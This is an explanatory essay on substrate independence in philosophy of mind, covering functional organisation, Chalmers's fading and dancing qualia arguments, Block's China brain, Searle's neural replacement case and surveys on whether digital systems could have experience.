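# Substrate independence: which parts of a conscious system can be replaced without changing its experience

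## The question and the terms needed to state it

Substrate independence, in the philosophy of mind, is the claim that a system need not be made of any particular material to be conscious. Here, a system is conscious when it has experience, meaning there is something it is like for it to see red or to have a headache. Philosophers call this phenomenal consciousness, and they call the qualities of experience, such as the look of red, "qualia". Every system that people confidently regard as conscious has a brain of living tissue. Philosophers dispute whether the tissue matters in itself or only because of what it does.

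Much of the debate centres on a thought experiment. In its simplest form, we replace a seemingly non-conscious part of a conscious system with something that does the same job in another material, and ask whether the system's experience changes. In *What Is a Mind?*, Zuboff replaces the visual cortex, the region at the back of the brain that processes signals from the eyes, with a gadget of wires and transistors. He stipulates that the gadget sends the speech centre and the rest of the brain exactly the impulses that the cortex would have sent, so the person must go on speaking and reaching for things just as before. Zuboff concludes that things would also look the same to the person, and takes this to support functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does rather than what it consists of. Other philosophers have used similar replacements to conclude that functionalism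 is false.

Both phrases used to set up the case are ambiguous. A "non-conscious part" might be a part with no experience of its own, as a single neuron presumably has none, or a part whose activity adds nothing to the experience of the whole. "The same job" might mean the same effect on behaviour or the same signals to neighbouring parts, and it might also include the steps the part uses to produce those signals. If producing experience counts as part of the job, the question is settled by definition. The question as first put therefore has no single answer, and most of the terms that follow specify one reading or another.

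### Functionalism and functional organisation

Functionalism is the view that the causal roles of a system's states fix its mental states, including its experiences, whatever the system is made of. On this view, pain is roughly whatever state is caused by injury and causes distress, wincing and a wish for it to stop. The physical state that plays this role in a given creature is the role's realizer, and different creatures may have different realizers. Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* sets out the argument using Turing machines, which are abstract computing devices defined completely by a list of states and rules. Many different physical devices can realize the same machine. If pain is a state of the machine, it cannot be a brain state, because creatures without brains could realize the same machine.

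Functionalists disagree about how experience is related to causal role. Some hold that an experience simply is a state with a certain causal role, while others hold that the two are distinct but linked by a law of nature.

We can say that two systems play out the same causal roles only if we can describe them without mentioning what they are made of. Chalmers (1995) gives the standard description, called a functional organisation, in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. It consists of components, a set of possible states for each component, and dependency rules. The rules specify how each component's next state depends on the previous states of all the components and the inputs to the system, and they also specify the system's outputs. A physical system has this organisation if we can divide it into parts whose causal relations match the rules.

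Any real system has many organisations at once, because one can divide it more or less finely. The fineness of the division is the grain. Chalmers notes that at a very coarse grain, a brain probably counts as a system of two components, its hemispheres. He wants a grain fine enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do, and thinks that in the brain, single neurons are probably fine enough. Because this standard refers only to behaviour, a critic could accept every definition so far and still hold that experience depends on causal detail too fine to affect behaviour.

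### A system of three components

A very small system shows how the terms fit together. It has three components, A, B and C, each of which is in state 0 or state 1 at any moment. Time runs in steps, and the rules are:

- A(t+1) = input(t)
- B(t+1) = A(t) AND C(t)
- C(t+1) = A(t) OR B(t)

The system's output at any moment is the state of C. With three two-state components, the system has eight possible states, and the rules determine which state follows each one.

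| Present state (A B C) | Output now | Next state if input is 0 | Next state if input is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 |
| 0 0 1 | 1 | 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 |
| 0 1 0 | 0 | 0 0 1 | 1 0 1 |
| 0 1 1 | 1 | 0 0 1 | 1 0 1 |
| 1 0 0 | 0 | 0 0 1 | 1 0 1 |
| 1 0 1 | 1 | 0 1 1 | 1 1 1 |
| 1 1 0 | 0 | 0 0 1 | 1 0 1 |
| 1 1 1 | 1 | 0 1 1 | 1 1 1 |

Suppose the components are nerve cells, with 1 for firing and 0 for silence, and we replace B with a small water tank that has two valves, one behind the other, on its inlet pipe. A signal from A opens one valve and a signal from C opens the other, so the tank fills only when both signals arrive together, and otherwise it drains. While the tank is full, a float switch sends C the same pulse that B sent when it fired.

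The tank has the same boundary function as the cell. A part's boundary function specifies what it sends to its surroundings for every possible history of inputs. B sends a pulse exactly when A and C were both in state 1 one step before, whatever happened earlier. The tank follows the same rule, with "full" in place of "firing". The rule for B is therefore unchanged, and so are the rules for A and C, because the only thing about B that affects them is whether a pulse arrives. All sixteen transitions in the table are the same as before, so the system has kept its organisation even though its material has changed.

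Two systems are functional isomorphs if they have the same organisation at a stated grain and are in corresponding states. Chalmers adds the condition about corresponding states because a sleeping twin might share a waking person's organisation but does not share their experiences. The condition also matters in the small system. If the surgeon swaps in an empty tank while the system is in state 0 1 1, the system changes to state 0 0 1. If the input is 0, the output then goes off one step early.

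The phrase "every possible history" matters because a replacement can leave one history unchanged and alter another. If the system starts at 0 0 0 and receives a single pulse of input, A fires, then C, and the system falls silent without B having fired. A dead cell in B's place would have made no difference to that run. If the system receives two pulses in a row, however, the output stays on for three steps with a working B and for only two with a dead one. The dead cell lacks counterfactual sensitivity, the capacity to have responded differently had its input been different. Whether such a capacity can matter to experience when it goes unused is one of the harder disputes in the subject.

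Whether two systems have the same organisation depends on the grain at which they are described. The tank contains valves and a float, and the cell contains ion channels, so the two systems no longer match once the description includes the insides of their parts. Drawing the boundary around B and C together can also change the organisation. A single four-state device could produce the same outputs as the pair in response to every possible input, but the system would then have two components instead of three. Matching the boundary function therefore preserves the organisation when the replaced part is one component at the chosen grain, but not necessarily when it covers several. Zuboff's gadget replaces a whole visual cortex, which covers a great many components.

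### Natural and logical possibility

According to Chalmers's principle of organisational invariance, functional isomorphs of a conscious system, at a fine enough grain, have exactly the same experiences as that system. Nobody thinks the three-cell system has any experience, but if it did, the principle implies that the version with the tank would have the same experience.

The principle is a conditional, so it can be true even if the only possible isomorphs of a human brain are made of neurons and their supporting cells, as Mogensen (2025) points out in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*. In that case, the principle would not help show that a machine could be conscious. Substrate independence could also hold even if the principle were false, because silicon systems might be conscious but have experiences unlike those of their biological counterparts.

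Absent qualia are one of two supposed cases that would refute the principle. In such a case, a functional isomorph of a conscious system has no experience at all. In Block's example, the people of China replace the neurons, and each person passes on signals according to rules. *The China Brain*, an extract from Block that circulates under that title, claims that such a system could be functionally equivalent to a person for perhaps an hour. Many readers find it incredible that the system would feel anything.

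In a case of inverted qualia, the isomorph has experiences, but they differ in quality from its counterpart's. It sorts ripe tomatoes from unripe ones and calls the ripe ones "red", just as its counterpart does, but when it looks at ripe tomatoes it has the kind of experience its counterpart has when looking at the sky. If such a case can occur, a system's organisation may be enough to give it some experience without determining which experience it has.

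Whether either case "can occur" depends on the sense of "can". A thing is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction, and naturally possible if it could happen under the actual laws of nature. A stone that falls upwards when dropped is logically possible but naturally impossible. Chalmers grants that absent and inverted qualia may well be logically possible, and says this alone would refute the versions of functionalism that identify experiences with functional states. But the principle of invariance is a claim about natural law, so the logical possibility of a counterexample is no evidence against it, just as the logical possibility of a world without relativity is no evidence against Einstein's theory.

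Zuboff holds that two systems with the same function must, as a matter of logic, have the same experience. This is a much stronger conclusion than Chalmers draws from a similar thought experiment, so an objection that refutes it may not refute his.

### Replacement cases before 1995

The gradual version of the case, in which neurons are replaced one at a time, grew out of an argument about understanding, not experience. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a room who follows written rules for manipulating Chinese symbols. The man's answers pass for those of a fluent speaker, though he understands no Chinese, and Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. One reply proposed a program that simulates every nerve firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle answered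 by imagining water pipes and valves arranged like the neurons, and thought it obvious that this system would understand nothing. He held that brains have the right "causal powers" for understanding, which programs lack.

In *The ‘causal power’ of machines*, a comment published alongside Searle's paper, Pylyshyn (1980) imagined integrated circuits replacing more and more of a person's brain cells, each with the same input-output function as the cell it replaced. If Searle was right, the person would in all likelihood keep talking as before, "except that you would eventually stop meaning anything by it". Pylyshyn meant this as a reason to reject Searle's view, which he found astonishing, and not as a prediction. He also asked which level of the brain's material was supposed to carry the meaning, since one could simulate any level Searle named.

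The philosopher Steven Savitt also argued against Searle, in a short comment printed in 1982 (Chalmers lists it under 1980). Savitt imagines a demon that does the work of a person's neurons, and uses it to challenge Searle's dismissal of the brain simulator. Tom Cuda's "Against Neural Chauvinism" (1985) opposes the view that only neurons will do. Gradual replacement is a problem for that view, because anyone who holds it has to say what happens to the mind along the way. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a version that includes the Chinese room. A patient named Otto loses neurons to disease, surgeons install artificial ones, and Searle, in his room, unknowingly operates them by radio. The people around Otto will notice no change, and the question is whether Otto will.

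By about 1990 the subject had shifted from meaning to experience. *What Is It Like to Be a Brain Simulation?* (2014) reports that the roboticist Hans Moravec thought conscious experience would survive the replacement of every neuron. It also describes a 1991 argument by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research. A functionally equivalent simulation of a brain would claim to be conscious, and Minsky saw no reason to suppose that it was lying. The argument is weak as it stands, because a system can say something false without lying. A critic who thinks the simulation has no experience will think either that it is sincerely wrong or that it has no subject who could be sincere.

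Searle took up the case in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), in a passage that Dennett (1993) quotes at length in *Review of Searle, The Rediscovery of the Mind*. Doctors put silicon chips into a failing visual cortex, and then into the rest of the brain, and Searle describes several possible outcomes. In the first, mental life continues unchanged. Dennett reports that Searle calls this empirically absurd but cannot rule it out on logical grounds. In the second, experience shrinks to nothing while the body carries on as usual, so that the patient, going blind, hears their own voice say that it sees a red object. In the third, the patient's mind is unharmed but the body is paralysed, and the doctors give the patient up for dead. *What Is It Like to Be a Brain Simulation?* oversimplifies this passage when it says Searle maintained that experience would gradually vanish. His purpose was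 to show that brain processes cause both mental life and behaviour, and that a substitute might preserve either without the other.

Chalmers remarks that the paralysis case has no bearing on organisational invariance, because chips that leave the body paralysed have not preserved the organisation. The case of shrinking experience does bear on it. Searle infers from this case that the chips have failed to produce consciousness. Dennett objects that the patient who fades away knows only that their own experience is going, and nothing in the story rules out that a new consciousness, with the old memories and the old name, has taken over the body and is speaking. He complains that Searle has left no way to find out, since the doctors could never distinguish this patient from one whose mental life had continued unchanged, and the patient could never tell them.

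## The view that organisation alone fixes experience

Dennett objected that nobody could ever tell Searle's fading patient from one whose mental life had continued unchanged. Chalmers accepts that no experiment can settle the question, and argues from plausibility instead. He supposes that silicon cannot support experience, works out what a person with a half-replaced brain would then have to be like, and finds such a person so implausible that he rejects the supposition.

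Chalmers published the case twice, first in the 1995 paper and then in a chapter of *The Conscious Mind* (1996), which goes through the same two thought experiments with more objections and replies. He uses the fading qualia argument against absent qualia and the dancing qualia argument against inverted qualia, though he thinks the second also works against absent qualia.

### What the principle claims

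The principle of organisational invariance holds that any system with "the same functional organization at a fine enough grain" as a conscious system has experiences of the same quality. Without the clause about grain, the principle would absurdly imply that a very simple machine with two parts organised like the brain's hemispheres has a human being's experiences. Chalmers adds in the book that the grain must be fine enough to fix cognitive states such as judgements, as well as what the system is disposed to do. He thinks that a grain which captures the mechanisms behind behaviour will also capture judgements. Both of his arguments need the grain to fix judgements, because they rely on what a half-replaced person would judge about their own experience.

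Chalmers holds that a law of nature links organisation to experience. He is a property dualist, meaning he takes experience to be a feature of the world over and above its physical features, and he sees no conflict between this and the principle. A dualist still needs laws that determine which physical systems have experience, and those laws could depend on organisation rather than material. He calls the resulting view nonreductive functionalism, on which organisation determines experience but experience need not be a kind of organisation. Materialists can accept the principle too.

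Even if Chalmers's arguments worked perfectly, they could not establish the stronger claim that organisation guarantees experience as a matter of logic. A proof that fading and dancing qualia involve a contradiction would show that if one system with organisation F has a certain experience, every system with F has it. But we know that at least one system with F has the experience only because human beings have both, and logic alone cannot establish that. Chalmers also does not take the principle that organisation fixes experience to be a basic law. He thinks it would be odd for the universe to have fundamental laws about anything as complicated as the organisation of a brain, and expects the principle to follow from simpler laws that nobody has found yet.

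Much of the resistance to the principle comes from cases like Block's, in which the people of China play the role of neurons. Chalmers replies that it is no more obvious that a mass of 100 billion neurons would have experience, yet it does. In the book he imagines the population sped up about a million times and shrunk to the size of a head, so that it would look a lot like a brain with tiny people in it. This weakens the intuition that the nation is not conscious, but gives no positive reason to think it is. Block points out, and Chalmers agrees, that we know neurons can give rise to experience but do not know whether people in their role can.

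Another worry is that the right organisation might be too easy to have. If organisation is all that matters, the economy of Bolivia or a pail of water might happen to have the organisation of a brain, and so have a mind. Chalmers calculates the odds for a system of a billion parts with ten possible states each, which has N = 10^1,000,000,000 possible total states. The system has the right organisation only if each of the N states would reliably lead to the correct next one. The chance of getting one transition right by luck is about 1 in N, so the chance of getting all of them right is about 1 in N^N. By the same calculation, a system of three two-state parts with no input, which has eight total states, would match a given organisation about once in 17 million tries (8^8). A pail of water can be divided into parts and states in many ways, which improves the odds, but Chalmers thinks not nearly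 enough.

### From a person to a silicon copy

Chalmers begins the fading qualia argument by assuming that absent qualia are naturally possible, so a functional isomorph of a conscious person could have no experience at all. He calls this isomorph Robot and supposes that it lacks experience because it is made of silicon chips. He then constructs a series of intermediate systems between the person and Robot, all with the same organisation and each only slightly different from the last.

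In the first of these, a chip replaces one neuron. Transducers digitise incoming electrical and chemical signals, the chip computes a response, and effectors convert it into the outputs the neuron would have produced. The chip could simulate the processes inside the neuron or use a table that lists an output for every input. It only has to give the same outputs as the neuron for the same inputs. This is enough to preserve the organisation, because the organisation is described at a level of detail where each neuron is a single component.

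Next, a second chip replaces a neighbouring neuron, and a digital link replaces the transducers and effectors between the two chips. As the silicon region grows, biochemistry remains only outside it and along its edge. If the glial cells, which support the neurons, turn out to play a part in the processing, chips replace them as well. At the end no neurons remain, and the system is in effect a copy of Robot.

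Everyone in the series is at the same basketball game. The person at the start hears the crowd, smells junk food, sees players in bright red and yellow, and has a throbbing headache. Robot takes in the same signals and behaves in the same way but experiences nothing. Experience has disappeared somewhere between them, which Chalmers says could happen either at a single step or gradually.

If experience vanished at a single step, one neuron would make the difference between a whole field of experience and none. A surgeon could swap the neuron and its chip back and forth, and the subject's experience of the game would disappear and return while the subject kept cheering. Chalmers finds this bizarre. The laws connecting brains with experience would contain an abrupt break unlike anything else in nature, and its location, whether at half silicon or three-quarters, would be arbitrary. If the neuron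 itself were replaced in smaller stages, the loss would depend on a few molecules.

Small causes sometimes have large effects, as in nonlinear systems. Chalmers replies that even in these systems the effect varies continuously with the cause, so intermediate causes have intermediate effects, which here would be faded experiences. He does not claim to have disproved sudden loss, but he says that it would need a jump in the fundamental laws and that no known fundamental law has one.

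The remaining possibility is that experience fades gradually, and Chalmers asks what it would be like to be Joe, a man halfway through the process. Where the original person sees bright red, Joe sees a faded pink. He has lost many of the distinctions between shades, he hears the roar of the crowd as a distant rumble, and his headache is only a very mild twinge. Joe reports none of this, because he is a functional isomorph of the original person. He exclaims at the vivid uniforms, describes subtle differences between reds that look alike to him, and may even complain about the noise. If judging is a matter of organisation, he also judges that what he says is true. He is then wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing and has no way of finding out.

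Chalmers grants that the description of Joe contains no contradiction, but thinks it very unlikely that the laws of nature allow such a person. In every familiar case, a conscious being with the right concepts can form reasonable judgements about its experience unless something impairs its reasoning. He sets aside one possible exception, people who deny their own blindness, because their reasoning is impaired, while Joe's works as well as the original person's.

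In everyday cases, unlike Joe's, weaker experience comes with weaker function. Someone falling asleep has less and less experience, but does not go on believing that they are wide awake. A dog experiences colour less richly than a human and is also worse at telling colours apart. Robot's false reports are easier to accept than Joe's, because with no experience at all there is arguably nobody there to be wrong.

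Joe would be less mistaken if, as Searle imagined, he knew what was happening but could not say so. Chalmers objects that nothing in the system could support this knowledge. The remaining neurons are among those that supported the thought "nice basketball game", and they are doing exactly what they did before, while the chips do what the missing neurons did. Unless beliefs are independent of everything going on in the system, Joe cannot have acquired the belief that his sight is failing, or the amazement and the wish to cry out that would go with it.

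Joe's phrase "red experience" may have changed its meaning and now refer to the pink experiences he has when he uses it. In a note to the book, Chalmers allows that this might make some of Joe's claims true. Joe's claims about distinctions would still be false, because he insists that two shades look different when they look the same to him.

The whole argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a functional isomorph of a conscious person could, under the actual laws of nature, have no experience.
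2. Then a series of functional isomorphs, each differing very slightly from the last, leads from a person with rich experience to a system with none.
3. Along this series, experience either vanishes at a single step or fades.
4. If it vanishes at a single step, the laws of nature contain a break unlike any other.
5. If it fades, there could be a rational and conscious being who is wrong about nearly everything he experiences.
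6. Neither is plausible, so the supposition is probably false.

*Fading qualia and dancing qualia* (Speaks 2018), a handout for students, reduces this argument to two premises: if absent qualia are possible then fading qualia are possible, and fading qualia are not possible. This version leaves out a step, since someone who thinks qualia could vanish suddenly can accept that absent qualia are possible and still deny that fading qualia are. The longer form also shows that an opponent has two options. Chalmers says that one can always accept that Joe is possible or accept the break in the laws, and that he aims to show how implausible both options are.

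The many tiny steps make the argument look like a sorites, an argument that reaches a false conclusion through steps too small to question. For example, a million grains of sand make a heap, and taking one grain from a heap leaves a heap, so a single grain is a heap. Mogensen says the parallel argument about replacement would be that the original person is conscious, and if any system in the series is conscious then so is the next, so Robot is conscious.

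Chalmers never uses the middle premise. He allows, for the sake of argument, that experience might fade by degrees until a very faint experience gives way to none. He rejects such fading because the people in the middle of the series would be so badly mistaken about their own experience. His argument against sudden loss concerns only a drop from rich experience to none, and does not require that one neuron can never make any difference. He is right that this is not the argument about the heap, although Mogensen thinks vagueness in the series still offers a way to avoid both alternatives.

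Chalmers denies that the same reasoning shows that behaviour alone fixes experience. If it did, a series of replacements could lead from a person to any machine that behaves the same way, including one Block describes, which stores an output for every pattern of inputs in one enormous table. Few people would expect the table to be conscious. Chalmers replies that systems which share only their behaviour need not share their judgements. A perfect actor can exclaim at a bright red without believing that he sees one, so a series of such systems need not contain anybody who is wrong about their experience. He also doubts that small steps could lead from a brain to the table while preserving behaviour throughout, and a sudden loss of experience is less strange if the steps are large. He therefore accepts that a table could replace one neuron without changing experience, but not that it could replace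 a whole brain.

Strictly, the principle covers only exact isomorphs, so someone could accept it and still believe that only their own organisation gives rise to experience. In response, Chalmers briefly suggests another series, in which the organisation itself changes gradually while the subject stays rational and keeps most of their beliefs about their experience. He expects experience to survive this series too, for much the same reasons.

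### A switch between two circuits

Joe's predicament does not arise in a series that ends in inverted qualia. Suppose the silicon isomorph sees blue where the person sees red. The systems in between might see some intermediate colour, perhaps one that no human has ever seen, but their experiences can be as vivid and finely differentiated as they claim. So if the fading argument succeeds, it shows that silicon isomorphs have rich experience, but not what that experience is like.

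Some colour inversions may actually occur. Certain genetic abnormalities make the retina's red-sensitive cones respond as green-sensitive ones normally do, and others do the reverse. Either kind alone causes colour blindness, but the philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin points out, in a paper Chalmers cites, that one person could in theory inherit both. That person would behave very much like other people, but might see red things the way others see green. Chalmers does not count such inversions against the principle, because crossing the connections between eye and brain changes the organisation, so the person is not a functional isomorph of someone with normal vision despite behaving alike.

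To argue against inversion between true isomorphs, Chalmers looks at the series in steps of 10 per cent, from a system with none of the brain replaced to one with all of it replaced. These ten steps lead from the person's red to the isomorph's blue. If every step were too small to notice, he says, the ten together could lead at most from one shade of red to a slightly different shade of red. At least one step must therefore be noticeable, in the sense that a single subject who had the experiences on either side of it could tell them apart. This holds whether the experience changes smoothly along the series or in sudden jumps.

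There must then be two systems that differ in at most a tenth of their make-up but have noticeably different experiences. Chalmers imagines himself as one of them, seeing red. He calls the other Bill and, for simplicity, supposes that Bill sees blue. They differ physically only in that Bill has a silicon circuit where Chalmers has neurons.

Surgeons now install a copy of Bill's circuit in Chalmers's head as a backup, with a switch. Both circuits receive signals from the rest of the brain, so their states stay in step, but only one at a time sends signals back. Keeping the states in step avoids the problem with the empty tank in the three-component system, where a replacement in the wrong state disrupted the output. Until someone flips the switch, the backup affects nothing and Chalmers still sees red. When the switch flips, the silicon circuit takes over and he becomes physically the same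 as Bill, apart from some idle neurons. Bill sees blue, so the apple on Chalmers's desk now looks blue to him instead of red. If the switch flips back and forth, his experience alternates between the two colours.

He notices nothing, because the two circuits send out the same signals and the rest of his brain goes on as it would have without the switch. He has no disposition to jump in surprise, remark that something odd is happening, or even lose his train of thought, since any such reaction would show that the circuits were not isomorphic. Yet he is rational and is staring straight at the apple. In the book, Chalmers finds this an order of magnitude harder to accept than Joe's case, because the unnoticed change is so immediate and striking. The same set-up can be used to argue against absent qualia, by switching from a system with vivid experience to one with tepid experience.

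He also imagines somebody performing the experiment, and says we already know that the subject will report a constant shade of red. He thinks this would not be proof but would be hard to dispute. That overstates the report's value as evidence, because the isomorphism of the circuits guarantees the same report whether or not the colour changes. Hearing it should not persuade anyone who expected an unnoticed change. The argument has to rest on the principle that a rational person who is paying attention can notice a significant change in their experience.

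Chalmers uses ordinary brains to support the principle that people would notice if their qualia were changing. Molecules in the brain constantly move, and atoms come and go. Natural selection would tend to keep the functions of the brain's mechanisms stable, but not properties that make no difference to function. If experience depended on these properties as well as on organisation, everyone's qualia might be changing all the time. People do not believe that this is happening, and Chalmers thinks that is because they accept the principle. Anyone who gives it up to allow for inverted qualia in silicon loses this reason for thinking that their own qualia are stable.

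A critic could reply that experience might depend on the difference between neurons and silicon without depending on where each molecule is. Chalmers says the only principled place to draw a line is at the level of function. This is a fair challenge to someone who says that material matters without specifying which physical property matters. It has less force against a theory that says experience depends on a particular physical property of neurons, provided that the property stays constant in a healthy brain.

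The philosopher Terry Horgan described to Chalmers a case in which colour experience seems quite able to change without any outward sign. Surgeons rewire the brain so that blue light puts its central areas into the state that red light used to cause. They then rewire everything leading out of those areas so that the rest of the brain functions as before. Chalmers agrees that the experience would almost certainly change while behaviour stayed the same. But he thinks the second rewiring would be a vast job, because the outputs include memories and instructions to the muscles, and simply swapping "red" wires for "blue" ones would not correct them all. The surgeons would probably have to simulate the central areas to find out what to send, and the simulation would then be producing the outputs. In any case, they would have changed the brain's organisation, so the person could form new beliefs.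 Chalmers imagines that he would notice the switch and feel as if a puppeteer were interfering with his actions.

Chalmers admits that some kinds of inversion slip through the dancing argument:

- **Very mild inversions.** Ten unnoticeable steps can add up to a small noticeable difference. Larger steps would catch more of these, but swapping half the brain might create a new person, and it would be no surprise if a new person noticed no change. He thinks that a fifth or a quarter might be safe. If colour experience depends mostly on a small area of the visual cortex, a single small swap could produce the whole inversion, and the gap would close.
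- **Differences of speed.** A circuit that runs much faster or slower than the brain cannot take its turn in it, although one could test a version adjusted to the right speed.
- **Differences of history.** If being born in the southern hemisphere were enough by itself to make red things look green, no switch could reveal it.
- **Unattended experience.** Colours might change at the edge of the visual field while the subject attended to something else.

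He replies that it would be arbitrary for experience to depend on organisation in every respect except one of these. That seems reasonable, but it means the full principle rests partly on expecting the laws of nature to be simple.

As the book went to press, Chalmers discovered that Zuboff had published essentially the dancing argument in 1994, with the stronger conclusion that dancing qualia can be ruled out by reason alone. Mogensen reports that by 2010 Chalmers regarded the fading argument as the stronger of the two. If only the fading argument succeeded, a silicon person would still have experiences as rich as a human's, but might see blue where the human sees red.

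### Small people and slips of paper

These arguments don't depend on silicon. Chalmers runs the series again with a tiny person, or homunculus, in place of each neuron. If the homunculi don't fit inside the skull, people of normal size can do the same work outside it by radio. The book also describes a series that starts from the silicon isomorph. Engineers gradually enlarge it until it covers many square miles and slow it down until a human being could keep up with it, and then people replace the chips one at a time. Both versions end with a system much like Block's nation, and the same choice arises. Either its experience is as rich as the original person's, or at some point in the series experience suddenly disappeared or there was somebody like Joe.

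The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland had objected that no nation could be large enough, because the retina alone can receive about 10^30,000,000 different patterns of input and each would need its own person. Chalmers points out that these patterns are combinations of the states of individual cells. A retina of 100 million cells, each either on or off, has about 10^30,000,000 possible patterns, but 100 million people can represent any of them, one person for each cell. The whole simulation needs no more people than the brain has cells.

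Chalmers then reduces the number of homunculi. Two neighbouring homunculi are replaced by one, who does both jobs and keeps a written record of each neuron's state. The mergers continue until a single worker, whom Chalmers calls a demon, runs around the skull updating billions of slips of paper, each according to what is on the others. This is essentially the situation of the man in Searle's room. If the organisation has survived, the arguments apply, and the system has the same experiences as the original brain.

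In the three-component system, the demon preserves the organisation only if he works out all three new values before he erases any of the old ones. If the slips carrying the states of A, B and C read 1 0 1 and the input is 0, the correct next state is 0 1 1. If he changes slip A to 0 and then uses the new value to work out B and C, he ends up with 0 0 0 instead. When he works out all three values first, each slip's next state depends on the previous states in the same way as each cell's did. The slips must also stay separate, since merging two of them would leave the system one component short.

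Chalmers thinks that the system formed by the slips, rather than the demon, would see red or understand Chinese. He argues that the interesting causal relations are the ones among the slips, since the demon only carries effects from one slip to another, which a simple look-up table could do. He says the same about a version in which the demon memorises all the slips and rules. In his view, there would then be two minds in one body, because the organisation of the remembered states is distinct from the organisation that gives the demon his own experiences.

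Many readers will take this as a reason to look for a mistake in the argument. Anyone more certain that the slips of paper have no experience than that Joe is impossible can reject its conclusion and infer that Joe, or a sudden loss of experience, is possible. Chalmers replies, as he did about the nation, that intuition would have ruled out experience in grey matter too. He adds that the slow work and the distracting demon make the slips look like an inert pile of symbols, when they are billions of parts affecting one another just as the neurons did.

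The same reasoning lets him answer the objection that a computer simulation of a hurricane makes nobody wet. Being a hurricane depends on wind speed and on what is moving, which a simulation does not reproduce. A causal loop, however, depends only on organisation, so a simulation of a system with a causal loop has one too. If the principle is true, experience also depends only on organisation.

### How widely the view is held

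In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, Chalmers (2023) still maintains that silicon is as suitable as carbon for consciousness and that what matters is how the parts connect. He regards the opposite view as a kind of biological chauvinism. He names his colleague Block among those who disagree. Block thinks that consciousness needs a sort of electrochemical processing that silicon systems lack.

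Support for functionalism depends a good deal on the version. In his 1996 book, Chalmers mentions informal surveys of academics and students on whether an account of everything the brain does would leave something about consciousness unexplained. Those who thought it would outnumbered the others by two or three to one. Someone in that majority will probably resist the claim that experience is a causal role, but can still accept the invariance principle, as Chalmers does.

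For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 people in February and March 2025 how likely it is that a computer system could, in principle, have subjective experience. The median answer was 90 per cent. Respondents thought brain simulations were the most likely kind of system to have it, as one would expect if many of them believed that organisation matters more than material.

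This is only indirect evidence about functionalism. Someone who thinks everything has some experience would also give a high figure, and a functionalist who thinks no computer could have the organisation of a brain might give a low one. The sample was also unrepresentative of philosophers and consciousness researchers. It included 18 specialists in digital minds, 18 people working on AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who already found digital minds plausible or important.

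## The view that the material makes its own contribution

A critic of organisational invariance can accept that a substitute would do everything the original part did for the rest of the system, but still deny that experience would survive the change. Block gave the most famous argument for this position in 1978, when he imagined a body run by the population of China. In most later discussions, each citizen replaces one neuron, but Block's original version works differently, which affects what it can prove.

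### A body run by the population of China

Block begins with a body that looks human but has a group of little men inside its hollow head. Nerves from the sense organs switch on a bank of lights, and a set of buttons works the nerves that control the muscles. A card on the wall shows the system's state. Each man has a single task. For example, if light 17 comes on while the card reads G, one man presses button 191 and changes the card to M. Together, the men carry out a machine table, which lists an output and a next state for every combination of present state and input. The table also describes a real person, so the body behaves as that person would. In the larger version, a billion citizens with two-way radios do the men's work, and satellites display the state.

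Block needs the system to run for only an hour. During that hour it has the person's organisation, because each citizen would have responded correctly even to inputs that never arrived. Block also thinks the system's slowness is irrelevant, since people might one day meet intelligent beings so slow that they could be understood only by speeding up films of them.

He doubts that this body has any experience, and takes this as a reason to doubt functionalism. He answers the objection that neurons are no likelier to produce experience by saying that people already know brains can produce it. He adds that the Chinese system, unlike people, was designed to imitate something, namely a person. Its design would therefore explain why the body screams and winces, and we need not suppose that it is in pain.

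This last point also applies to neural replacement, because engineers would design the chips to imitate neurons. It is another reason to treat a patient's reports as poor evidence that experience has survived, though the fading qualia argument does not depend on those reports.

The original example does not directly count against Chalmers's principle, because the Chinese system and a brain are organised differently at the level of neurons. The system has a single card showing its overall state, while a brain has billions of cells, each with its own state. Someone who accepts the principle can therefore agree with Block that the body feels nothing. The table would also need far more people than China has, since it requires a separate person for each combination of state and input. The Churchlands' objection about the retina is correct about such a table, though it fails when each person plays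 the part of a cell. Block can answer that he only needs the system to be possible in the widest sense, because his target is the claim that experiences are identical with functional states, which Chalmers also rejects.

Block's case also depends on the lack of a good argument for the opposing view. He holds that we should not accept a doctrine with an absurd consequence if nothing independently supports the doctrine or the consequence, and nobody can explain the absurdity away. Seventeen years later, Chalmers tried to supply that support with his fading qualia argument.

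The same paper describes a replacement that Block thinks would leave experience unchanged. In a distant region of space, people smaller than electrons build ships the size of elementary particles and fly them so that they behave like ordinary oxygen, carbon and other elements. A traveller settles there, eats the local plants and breathes the local air, and within a few years consists mostly of ships. Block thinks the traveller could still feel pain, because the electrochemical mechanisms at the synapses, the junctions between neurons, would work as before. So even in 1978 he thought that experience might need a certain kind of mechanism, but not that the mechanism must ultimately be made of one kind of matter. A chip that produces a neuron's output by other means would lack that mechanism.

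### What Searle's patient believes

Searle's story in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* is about replacing parts of a single brain, so it bears directly on Chalmers's series. In the most relevant of his three outcomes, the patient's experience shrinks while their behaviour stays the same, and they want to cry out "I'm going totally blind". Chalmers replies that a system with unchanged organisation could not form this new belief.

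Chalmers's reply works against Searle's story even if function does not fix belief. This matters because Searle thinks a system can run the right program and understand nothing. Chalmers assumes only that a new belief must show up somewhere in what the system is doing, unless beliefs do not depend on the brain at all. Suppose the surgeons have so far replaced only the visual cortex. The neurons that the patient thinks and speaks with are still there, receive the same impulses as before, and fire in the same way. Someone who holds that beliefs depend on living neurons should conclude that the patient's beliefs have not changed. The thought "I'm going blind" can hardly be in the chips either, because in Searle's story the chips fail to produce mental states.

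The argument does not work against someone who says that beliefs disappear along with experience. As the chips spread into the areas used for thinking, the patient might believe less and less while talking as much as ever. Pylyshyn said Searle's view had the same implication for meaning. Chalmers objects that it would be capricious for the same organisation to yield "pretty colors!" in neurons and "Alas!" in silicon. That objection is fair if a belief turns into its opposite, but a belief lapsing is no stranger than an experience lapsing, which this opponent already accepts.

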